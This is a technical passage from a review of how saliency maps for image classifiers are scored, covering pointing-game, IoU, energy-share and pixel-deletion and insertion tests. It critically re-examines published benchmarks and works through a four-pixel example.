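The pointing game uses only a map's highest point. Zhang and colleagues divide hits by attempts for each class of object and then average over the classes. Always pointing at the middle of the image scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, about 11 points below CAM, because subjects are often central. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report results on a harder subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is present. On that subset, pointing at the middle scores 42.6%, CAM 61.9% and the gradient 61.4%.

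Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and keep the pixels with values of at least a threshold $\tau$. If $A_\tau$ is the set of these pixels and $G$ is the marked region, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|}$$

IoU falls both when the map misses part of the region and when it spills over the edge, so it favours maps that fill the whole object evenly. A method can therefore do well at pointing and badly on IoU. The contrastive version of Zhang and colleagues' method is an example. For an elephant, it subtracts the evidence for "not an elephant" from the evidence for "elephant", and it usually marks only the most distinctive part of the animal. On GoogLeNet it scored highest in the pointing game, with 85.1%. When they drew boxes around the thresholded maps and required an IoU of 0.5 with the true box, it failed on 57.0%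 of images, compared with 48.1% for CAM and 41.6% for the gradient.

The area under the IoU curve integrates $\mathrm{IoU}(\tau)$ over a range of thresholds instead of using a single one. It favours maps with a flat top and steep sides, because their outline stays the same at every threshold.

Energy share is the fraction of a map's positive value that lies inside the marked region, and it needs no threshold. *Score-CAM* introduced it as the "energy-based pointing game". It favours compact maps with little value outside the region. In the extreme case, a map with a single bright pixel gets a perfect score if that pixel is inside it, as Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*.

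The gap between two methods can be much larger in energy share than in the pointing game. *G-CAME* (2023) compares a CAM method for object detectors with D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors. The CAM method scored 98% in the pointing game against 86% for D-RISE, while its energy share was more than 65% against 18.4%. *G-CAME* attributes the larger gap to reduced noise. Another possible cause is RISE's positive offset, which lowers the energy share even when the peak is in the right place.

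The next table gives scores for maps from the four-pixel example, with pixels 1 and 2 as the marked region. The IoU columns use maps after ReLU and division by their maximum, and the integral runs from 0.05 to 0.95. LIME treats pixels 1 to 3 as one superpixel and pixel 4 as another, so its map is $(2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0)$.

| Map | Pointing game | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve | Energy share |
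|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | hit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | hit | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| RISE | hit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| LIME | three-way tie | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Gradient magnitude | miss | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

Gradient times input beats RISE at a threshold of 0.3 and loses to it at 0.7.

### Seven methods on 500 skin images

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the threshold matters on real images. Aksoy fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell melanoma from other skin lesions and made maps for 500 test images, 167 of which showed melanomas. The marked region was the outline of the lesion. The seven methods were Grad-CAM, LIME, four variants of integrated gradients (IG), and XRAI, which builds on IG but scores whole image segments. The last column below is the area under the IoU curve, computed from 19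 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.2784 | 0.2331 | 0.1483 | 0.1844 |
| LIME | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1565 | 0.1409 |
| SmoothGrad-IG | 0.1980 | 0.1095 | 0.0536 | 0.1172 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1856 | 0.1266 | 0.0671 | 0.1146 |
| Blur IG | 0.1425 | 0.0785 | 0.0467 | 0.0979 |
| Guided IG | 0.1508 | 0.0788 | 0.0412 | 0.0968 |
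| Plain IG | 0.0904 | 0.0422 | 0.0200 | 0.0606 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score does not change, because the other methods score lower as the threshold rises. Outliers make this drop worse for integrated gradients, since a high threshold then leaves only specks. Aksoy concludes that many published rankings may be artefacts of the threshold and recommends using the area under the curve instead. XRAI scores highest on that measure, and the difference between SmoothGrad-IG and Grad-CAM is not statistically significant (p = 0.156).

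LIME's score stays the same to four decimal places across thresholds, which suggests that the code had turned its map into a binary mask. Such a mask can't lose pixels as the threshold rises, so LIME's climb to first place probably reflects its output format. Aksoy attributes the constant score to LIME's superpixels, but superpixels with different coefficients would drop out of the map at different thresholds.

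The headline percentages also exaggerate the effect. Aksoy reports a swing of 236 percentage points for plain IG, because its area is 33% below its IoU at a threshold of 0.3 and 203% above it at 0.7. The IoU fell only from 0.09 to 0.02, and plain IG came last at all three thresholds.

The experiment has two further problems as a comparison of method families. Aksoy applied LIME to probabilities and the other methods to logits. Aksoy also computed Grad-CAM at the third of the network's four main blocks, although fine-tuning changed only the fourth block and the classifier.

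### What averaging over thresholds leaves in

The thresholds span 0.9, so integrating LIME's constant IoU of 0.1565 over them gives 0.1565 × 0.9 = 0.1409. This calculation lowers the score of every binary map by 10%, so a perfect one scores 0.9. Aksoy lists LIME's drop as a statistically significant difference, but it results only from the width of the threshold range. Dividing all the areas by 0.9 converts them to average IoUs without changing the ranking.

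The score's dependence on scale is harder to remove. Squaring the values of a map that runs from 0 to 1 keeps every pixel in the same order, but a pixel now passes the threshold $\tau$ only if its old value was at least $\sqrt{\tau}$. Substituting $s = \sqrt{\tau}$ over the full range of thresholds gives

$$\int_0^1 \mathrm{IoU}_{M^2}(\tau)\, d\tau = \int_0^1 \mathrm{IoU}_M(s)\, 2s\, ds$$

Using the area under the curve avoids having to choose one threshold, but the scale of the map still determines how much each threshold counts. For example, squaring the map has the same effect as leaving it unchanged and giving high thresholds more weight.

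Squaring the values in a map can reverse a ranking. In the four-pixel example, gradient times input gives $(1, 0.5, 0, 0)$, with an area of 0.675. Squaring changes this map to $(1, 0.25, 0, 0)$ and lowers its area to 0.55. LIME's map, $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, is unchanged by squaring and keeps its area of 0.6, so it ranks below gradient times input before squaring and above it afterwards. Researchers do use squared values in practice. For example, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) include squared gradients among the variants they test in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*.

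IoU also tends to rise with the size of the target, even for a useless map. Aksoy reports that Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, and treats such differences as a guide to choosing a method. But a map that marks the whole image has an IoU equal to the lesion's share of the image at every threshold. The large lesions filled at least 84,880 of 589,824 pixels, or 14.4%, so this map would score at least 0.13 on them. Plain IG (0.087), Blur IG (0.096) and Guided IG (0.121) all scored less. Any table of localisation scores should include this whole-image map.

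### Cutting every map at the same area

One can keep the same number of pixels from each map, such as the top 10%, instead of applying the same threshold to every map. Only the ranking of the pixel values then matters, so squaring, min-max scaling and adding a constant have no effect.

In the four-pixel example, the top half of each map is two pixels. Gradient times input, Grad-CAM and RISE all select pixels 1 and 2 and have an IoU of 1. RISE's offset, which lowered its other scores, does not affect its IoU. Gradient magnitude selects pixels 3 and 4 and has an IoU of 0.

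LIME gives three pixels the same score, but only two can be selected. Selecting pixels 1 and 2 gives an IoU of 1, while either of the other pairs gives 1/3. The average over the three possible pairs is 5/9, or about 0.56.

Ties like this are common in enlarged maps. The top 10% of a 224 by 224 image is about 5,018 pixels, or 4.9 cells of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid. If the software enlarges the grid by copying values, the cutoff falls inside the fifth-ranked cell, and a program that breaks ties by pixel number will take the upper rows of that cell first. Clipping also creates ties at zero. If Grad-CAM is positive on only 6% of the image, the remaining 4% has to come from pixels tied at zero.

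When $m$ pixels tie for $s$ places, counting each as $s/m$ of a pixel avoids an arbitrary choice among them. The share of the selected area inside the region then equals its average over all ways of breaking the tie. For LIME, each of the three tied pixels counts as 2/3, and two of them lie inside the region, so the share is (4/3)/2, or 0.67.

The evaluator must still choose how many pixels to keep. If the object fills 5% of the image, the top 10% of pixels can't achieve an IoU above 0.5. Arras and colleagues avoid this ceiling by keeping as many pixels as the marked region contains, and they call the share of those pixels that falls inside the region relevance rank accuracy. Their formula requires strictly decreasing values, so it leaves ties undefined. When the two areas are equal, a share of $r$ corresponds to an IoU of $r/(2-r)$, so reporting both adds no information for a single image.

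An equal-area score also ignores pixels ranked just below the cutoff. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a map with a value of 1 on the relevant object, 0.8 on an irrelevant one and 0.001 elsewhere. Keeping as many pixels as the relevant object contains gives a perfect IoU. The energy share is 0.75 for the relevant object and 0.24 for the irrelevant one, which reveals the error. An equal-area score is better for comparing families whose values have different scales, but energy share is a useful addition for maps with a meaningful zero.

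### Finding the object and finding the evidence

All these scores are based on the assumption that a good map marks the object. But in Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar's example, a network may recognise a baseball bat by the player and the glove, and a correct map would then miss the bat. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* gives a medical example in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. If the network relies on the cross, a map that marks it is correct, even though it looks wrong to a doctor.

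The network itself can also cause a low score. Fresz and colleagues built grids of four photographs and found much lower energy shares when the classes were two similar breeds of mountain dog than when they were cats and sports cars. A network that can't tell the two breeds apart responds similarly to photographs of either one.

Researchers still score saliency maps against object outlines. *ConEx* (2026) reports average IoUs of 0.52 for RISE, 0.58 for Grad-CAM and 0.63 for Score-CAM on one of its networks. These figures are useful for locating objects without training a detector, but they don't establish which map best describes the network.

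One alternative is to plant a feature that the network will learn to use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* trains a classifier on images in which a white corner square goes with the label "automobile". When the square was present, the map's peak landed on it in 96% of cases for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. When it was absent, the peak still landed in that corner in 56% and 92%. The textbook concludes that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector of the shortcut. That may be right, since the absence of a square is also informative. However, Grad-CAM can mark places that have no influence on the output, as the masked VGG16 showed.

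Tests with planted features also need a control network, trained on images where those features don't predict the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The first network's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates the classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that the network used the watermark.

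Clark and colleagues then divided each map's average value inside the watermarked area by its average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, but the network's learned reliance on watermarks explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Clark and colleagues tested five gradient or backpropagation methods and took absolute values, so the result may not hold for signed maps, CAM or occlusion. Still, if a method highlights a planted watermark even for a network that ignores it, the highlighting is weak evidence that the method works.

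### SMERF

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar built a benchmark called SMERF in which they control which objects the network must use to predict the label. Its images are 64 pixels wide and contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a box 10 pixels wide and a box 4 pixels wide. In one simple rule, the label depends only on whether the large box is present. In one complex rule, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter otherwise. The researchers check that the network has learned the rule by testing it on images that differ in a single object.

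A map counted as successful if more than half of its total value fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not. Under the complex rules, integrated gradients and two related methods, LRP and DeepLIFT, only just reached the threshold, and Grad-CAM fell further. Integrated gradients marked nearly every object in the image whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

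Resolution may explain part of Grad-CAM's larger fall. The network for the complex rules had four convolutional layers that each halve the grid, while the one for the simple rules had three. With four, each cell in the last layer covers about 16 by 16 pixels, 16 times the area of the small box. A map that coarse can't put half of its value on the box even if it picks the right cell. SMERF included no occlusion method, so it compares only two of the three families.

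### FunnyBirds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, cover all three types of method. Their dataset contains computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They measure a part's true importance as the drop in the class's logit when they redraw the same bird without it. They also train the networks on birds with missing parts, so the redrawn images resemble the training data.

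Scoring a map starts with adding up its values within each part. One test measures the rank correlation between these sums and the parts' true importances. Others check whether the map identifies enough parts to determine the species and whether it changes correctly with the class. The overall score is the average of the three kinds of test. The table shows this score and, after the slash, the rank correlation, converted from a scale of 0 to 1 back to the usual −1 to 1.

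| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.40 |
| RISE | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.30 / none | 0.29 / none | 0.30 / none |

CAM methods have the highest rank correlation on VGG16, gradient methods on ResNet-50 and occlusion on the transformer. The lead on ResNet-50 is too small to rely on, since retraining a network changed some of these correlations by 0.04 to 0.06. Averaging the gradient methods would hide the difference between integrated gradients, which has the most consistent overall score, and gradient times input, which is among the weakest methods on every network.

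LIME's low scores also result from the format of its map. Hesse and colleagues treated the map as binary, which leaves the importance of each part undefined, so they entered zeros for two of the three kinds of test. On the third, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91, close to integrated gradients. They advise caution when comparing different types of explanation.

The benchmark also uses a threshold, counting a part as important if it holds more than a certain percentage of the map's total. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, which used the benchmark in 2026, describes searching from 1% to 50% for the best cut-off.

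FunnyBirds also defines importance as the effect of removing a part, which is closer to what occlusion measures than to sensitivity. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) therefore separates the original test from one in which the researchers fill in a part or replace its texture. A map that predicts the effect of deleting a wing may not predict the effect of repainting it.

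## Scoring maps by removing pixels

FunnyBirds could measure a wing's importance by redrawing the bird without it. For ordinary photographs, researchers usually replace pixels in the order a map ranks them and record how the model's output changes. This method requires no hand-marked regions and tests the model's behaviour rather than an object's position. However, the result depends on what replaces the pixels, how many are replaced at a time and how the software orders tied values.

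### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two usual tests together with RISE. Deletion works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Run the intact image through the model and record the output.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels to a constant, such as black, and record the output again.
4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the output against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

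In the deletion test, a good map makes the model's output fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the order that deletion removes them, so a larger area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues restored pixels onto a blurred image because the sharp edges of a patch on a plain canvas can create false evidence. An oval patch, for example, may look like a balloon. For deletion they preferred to replace pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can guess what a small blurred patch contained.

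In the four-pixel example, the contributions are $(2, 1, -0.5, 0)$, so the contribution map removes the pixels in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The gradient-magnitude map removes them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. With black as the replacement and one pixel per step, the outputs are:

| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution order | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.19 |
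| Gradient-magnitude order | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.19 |
| Average over all orders | 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0 | 1.25 |

Gradient magnitude does worse than a random order.

Insertion is the same test as deletion with the least important pixels first, as long as both use the same replacement. For example, restoring the two highest-ranked pixels produces the same image as removing all the others. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) adds that removing the most important pixels first tests the map's high values, while removing the least important first tests its low values.

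Papers use "deletion" for different procedures. *FRInGe* (2026) follows Petsiuk and colleagues' protocol but blurs the deleted pixels, an option those researchers had rejected for deletion. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026), a study of rock images, removes whole superpixels and reports the area above the curve.

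| Paper | First to go | Replacement | Steps | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues | most important pixels | constant | $N$ pixels each | low |
| *FRInGe* | pixels with the largest absolute colour value | blur | fractions of the image | low |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?* | least important pixels | average of each colour channel | 128 levels, up to 90% | high |
| *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* | superpixels with the highest average value | values computed from the input | 20 groups of superpixels | high |

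The sorting rule can also vary. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) sorts by absolute or signed values, depending on the convention of the method being tested. In the four-pixel example, sorting the contributions by absolute value puts pixel 3, which counts against the class, ahead of pixel 4, which has no effect. This raises the area from 0.19 to 0.31.

### How the replacement value picks the winner

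Black favours the contribution map in the linear network because blackening pixel $i$ lowers the output by exactly $w_i x_i$. Noise can favour the gradient instead. Suppose the evaluator adds independent noise with an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$ to each selected pixel. The output is then as likely to rise as to fall, so the natural score is the squared change. For a set $S$ of selected pixels, its expected value is

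$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 \sum_{i \in S} w_i^2$$

The brightness of the pixels no longer matters, and a larger area is now better. The squared weights are $(0.25, 1, 4, 9)$, which gives the following changes in units of $\sigma^2$.

| Pixels with noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution order | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 10.25 | 14.25 | 4.72 |
| Gradient-magnitude order | 0 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 14.25 | 10.78 |
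| Average over all orders | 0 | 3.56 | 7.13 | 10.69 | 14.25 | 7.13 |

The ranking has reversed, and now the contribution map does worse than a random order.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for linear models in general. With black as the replacement, gradient times input, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion all have the best possible deletion score, because all four rank pixels by $w_i x_i$. With uniform noise, according to the paper, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad have the best score.

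The proof of the second result has a sign problem. The noise lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/2, so adding it to a pixel raises the expected output by $w_i/2$. Starting with the lowest signed weight therefore gives the lowest deletion score, but the proof starts with the highest. In the four-pixel network, the highest-first order gives expected outputs of 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4.75 and 3.75, while the lowest-first order gives 2.5, 1.5, 1.75, 2.25 and 3.75. Centring the noise on zero doesn't fix the proof, because the expected output then stays at 2.5 whatever the order. The gradient gives the best order only with a score such as the squared change in output.

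In its list of replacements, the paper also describes filling pixels with noise, while the proposition adds noise to them. In a linear model, filling a pixel with this noise has the same expected effect as setting it to 1/2. The best map would then be integrated gradients from a grey reference image rather than the plain gradient.

The experiments are better evidence than the proposition. Picard and colleagues used deletion to score more than 15 methods on a ResNet50, with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the deleted pixels with fills that included black, average colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill. Deletion rankings were equally unstable on a vision transformer.

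Other studies also found that the ranking of saliency methods depends on what replaces the removed pixels. In a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a transformer method, consistently had the best deletion scores, but which of them came first depended on the replacement. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) filled removed areas using a generative model. The resulting ranking differed considerably from those based on simpler replacements, especially for convolutional networks.

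An occlusion method can also score better when it replaces pixels the same way the test does. RISE dims pixels towards black, and it had the best (lowest) deletion score in the paper that introduced both RISE and the deletion test, with 0.108 on ResNet50 against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for sliding-window occlusion. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, estimated this advantage for Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of missing regions. With the test's own replacement, Shapley values scored 0.47 on a measure where random maps score zero. With the replacement that matched worst, they scored 0.40, which still beat every other method in the comparison.

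### Removing information or keeping the image realistic

A replacement should remove the information in a pixel without producing an image unlike any in the training set. The network may handle such an image poorly, so its output could fall even if the removed pixels were unimportant.

Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, looked for this problem in a ResNet50 trained on bird photographs. They plotted the network's internal representations of 100 images during deletion and insertion, along with those of 500 unaltered images. With 40% of an image blacked out, its representation was already far from those of the unaltered images. Blurring also moved the representations away, though apparently less far.

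Picard and colleagues measured information removal as the fall in the network's logits, and strangeness as the image's distance to the nearest training image in the network's feature space. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. The network often made a confident class prediction even for an image made up entirely of replacement values, so these supposedly empty images still contained evidence.

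Filling the gap with a generative model can restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues use the example of a network that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If a map correctly ranks the snow first, the snow is removed, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow based on the rest of the scene. The network's output hardly changes, so the correct map gets a poor score.

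Their own solution is to generate one image per network that makes the activations entering the last layer zero, and to take replacement pixels from it. This gave a better balance on their two measures. However, the method optimises almost directly for those measures, since zero activations give the last layer no class evidence. The better balance therefore doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of saliency methods is more accurate.

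### Why insertion looks stable

In Picard and colleagues' ResNet50 experiments, changing what replaced the removed pixels affected the insertion ranking much less than the deletion ranking. They don't take this as a reason to trust insertion, because it starts from an image with no original pixels and about 80% of its score comes from images far from the training data. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score comes from images that are still fairly normal.

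Insertion seems to reward the map that most quickly reveals something the network can recognise, largely regardless of the canvas to which pixels are added. The insertion ranking was less stable on the vision transformer, so its apparent robustness to the choice of canvas may be partly a property of the ResNet.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows more directly how insertion can mislead. Zhang and McMillan searched for the nested sets of pixels that raised the target's score fastest, and averaged these sets into a map. The maps had the highest insertion scores in their comparison but were noisy and fragmented. Zhang and McMillan then switched off the internal channels that had supported the network's prediction on the original photograph. About 80% of the insertion score remained, so the selected pixels were producing the same prediction largely through features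 that hadn't supported the original one.

Some methods optimise the test directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, trains its maps on deletion and insertion. A good score on those tests then shows that the training worked, but only a different test can show whether the map explains the original prediction.

### A symmetric score

Blücher and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the replacement by combining both removal orders. They ranked six methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs in 40 set-ups, which covered five kinds of replacement, four numbers of superpixels and two versions of ResNet50. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first and 23 when they removed the least important first. They point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could choose the set-up in which it did best.

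The reason they give is that the replacement limits how much a map can improve on a random order. Let $R$ be the area under the probability curve for random removal. A replacement that quickly destroys the prediction makes $R$ small. If $R$ is 0.2, a map can lower the area by at most 0.2 when the most important regions go first, but can raise it by up to 0.8 when the least important go first. Adding the two improvements gives the symmetric relevance gain:

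$$\mathrm{SRG} = (R - A_{\text{most first}}) + (A_{\text{least first}} - R) = A_{\text{least first}} - A_{\text{most first}}$$

$R$ cancels, a random map scores zero, and the highest possible score is 1 for every replacement. The 40 set-ups then gave only 7 rankings, which differed mainly in the order of the lower-ranked methods. One formula in the paper swaps the labels of the two areas. A low area is better when the most important pixels are removed first, and a high area is better when the least important are removed first.

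Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 methods and 10 replacements on a ResNet50 and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues did not include replacements that remove much information. This can't be the whole explanation, because Blücher and colleagues did use patches from other training images, which made the network's confidence fall steeply.

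The choice of output may be another reason. Blücher and colleagues score probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1, and the fixed maximum of 1 depends on that range. Picard and colleagues define their scores on the logit, which is unbounded.

The four-pixel network shows how the symmetric score can fail on raw scores. With black as the replacement, the contribution map has areas of 2.3125 for least-first removal and 0.1875 for most-first, so its SRG is 2.125. With white, at a brightness of 4, the areas are 4.5625 and 7.9375, and the SRG is −3.375. The same map therefore scores much better than random with black and much worse than random with white. In a linear network the two areas always add up to $2R$, so their difference ranks maps in the same order as either area alone.

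The symmetric score is still a useful summary of how well a map identifies both the most and least important pixels. But the evaluator needs to try several ways of replacing pixels, including some that remove a lot of information.

### Ties and the size of each step

Deletion requires a complete order of the pixels, and coarse maps don't provide one. In the four-pixel example, Grad-CAM's map is $(3, 3, 0, 0)$, so the software has to break the tie within each pair. The four possible orders have areas of 0.19, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.56. Grad-CAM's area could therefore equal the contribution map's or be three times as large, depending on tie-breaking that is unrelated to the explanation.

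A common setting removes 224 pixels per step from a 224 by 224 image, so removing one cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map takes more than four steps. All the pixels in a cell have the same Grad-CAM score, so the scores don't determine the order in which they are removed. Enlarging the map with bilinear interpolation breaks most of these ties, but the order within a cell then comes from the interpolation.

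*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) reports a similar problem with ShearletX, which selects some components of an image and leaves the rest unranked. Its deletion curve fell quickly at first, then more slowly once the selected components had been removed. For the pixel comparison, the researchers changed the method's settings so that fewer pixels would be tied in rank.

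Breaking ties at random and averaging over several draws removes the advantage a map can get from an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) breaks ties at random in the pointing game because a uniform map would otherwise score 100%.

Removing more pixels per step makes a coarse map's score less arbitrary, but the score then ignores some of the detail in a fine map. With two pixels per step, the outputs for Grad-CAM are 2.5, −0.5 and 0, whatever the order within each pair, and the area is 0.375. The contribution map gets the same score, although it also ranks the pixels within each half correctly.

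*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks 17 methods on several removal tests. In one of its tables, occlusion was 16th when the test flipped individual pixels and 3rd when it changed whole regions. Score-CAM was 12th on deletion and 1st on a test that removes superpixels, while the plain gradient fell from 9th to 14th. Integrated gradients rose from 14th to 6th even though it scores individual pixels, so how coarse a map is isn't the only influence on its rank.

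Fine-grained maps can also score higher because removing scattered pixels damages the image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that isolated black pixels lower the output partly by making the image unnatural, regardless of what information was removed. A related effect may explain a result in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that filled in removed pixels with simple inpainting. Integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop in output, but the curve then stalled. The review describes this as a kind of adversarial example, a small change that fools the network, and reports that occlusion did not have this problem.

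The study of rock images removes the same superpixels for every method, which compares all the maps at the same level of detail. But this favours methods that scored those superpixels in the first place. Blücher and colleagues' final comparison used 25 superpixels per image. They computed occlusion scores directly on these superpixels and averaged the other methods' pixel scores within each one.

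| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, matching replacement | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst mismatch | 0.40 |
| LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network | 0.35 |
| Occlusion of one superpixel at a time | 0.33 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

They conclude that occlusion-based maps are significantly more faithful than pixel-wise ones. The table supports this for Shapley values, but plain occlusion scored slightly below LRP despite having the same granularity as the test. Taking absolute values before averaging raised the score of gradient times input from 0.05 to 0.19. This fits the earlier finding that batch normalisation makes the signs of its values unreliable in ResNets.

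Evenly spaced steps can also be too large. In very large images, the first step can remove the entire relevant region, so the curve can't show whether the map ranked that region first. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* therefore spaces the steps logarithmically, from $2^{-18}$ to $2^{-4}$ of the image for one of its removal tests.

### Consistency from image to image

An average over thousands of images can rank methods clearly even when their order varies between images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) compared four saliency methods with an edge detector that ignores the network, on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each test ranked them from image to image. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

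The highest alpha was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum. It came from replacing the 100 most important pixels with the average colour. With random colours, alpha was 0.22. Tomsett and colleagues also tried a faithfulness correlation, which compares map values with the effects of changing single pixels. Its average was close to zero for every method, and it also gave a null result in a later benchmark of thirteen methods.

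Removing the least important pixels first almost reversed the ranking, and the edge detector was among the best. Edge-like maps have low values in large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information. Maps with negative values did worse than random, because this order removes the evidence against the class first. These maps did better than random on images that the network classified less confidently.

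These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration, not a general law. Blücher and colleagues' later work with 40 set-ups supports the warning about replacements and removal order. Fresz and colleagues have since proposed other reliability checks, also based on psychological testing.

### Scores that use the map's values

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. Gomez and colleagues varied the contrast of a Score-CAM map from diffuse to tightly focused, and every version had the same deletion and insertion scores. They therefore proposed deletion correlation, which compares the saliency value of each removed area with the resulting drop in the model's output. On bird photographs, RISE scored 0.57, while the CAM methods scored between 0.32 and 0.36. Insertion correlation was close to zero or slightly negative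 for all of these methods.

Gomez and colleagues wanted to measure whether a map is calibrated, meaning that a region with twice the value has twice the effect. Correlation doesn't fully test this. In the four-pixel network, RISE gives pixels 1 and 2 values of 2.25 and 1.75, although pixel 1 contributes twice as much as pixel 2. The map's deletion correlation is still 1, because adding a constant to every value doesn't change a correlation.

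In 2024, Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed a score that does penalise such an offset. Let $M_k$ be the model's output after $k$ insertion steps, scaled to run from 0 to 1 and never fall. Let $D_k$ be the share of the map's total absolute value in the pixels restored so far. The magnitude-aligned score (MAS) for insertion is the area under

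$$M_k - |M_k - D_k|$$

For the clipped contribution map $(2, 1, 0, 0)$, $M_k$ and $D_k$ are both 0, 0.67, 1, 1 and 1 when insertion starts from black, so the penalty is zero and the score is 0.79. Adding 1 to every value in the map leaves the pixel order unchanged but spreads the total more evenly, and the score falls to 0.63. The penalty also lowers the score of maps with correct negative values. The exact contribution map, $(2, 1, -0.5, 0)$, scores 0.73, less than the clipped map, which sets the evidence against the class to zero.

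Walker and colleagues repeated Tomsett and colleagues' consistency check on ImageNet with a ResNet101. Alpha was 0.48 for ordinary insertion and 0.38 for deletion. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score raised alpha to 0.66, and doing the same with MAS gave 0.72, so most of the gain over either test alone came from the subtraction. On satellite images, alpha for the subtracted MAS score was only 0.24 with the same type of network.

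This check used three methods whose maps look very different, which makes a consistent ranking easier to achieve. Guided backpropagation consistently ranked first under MAS because its maps are sharp and contain little noise. Those maps have been criticised for hardly depending on the class, so a consistent ranking can still favour the wrong map.

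## Measuring and viewing the agreement between two maps

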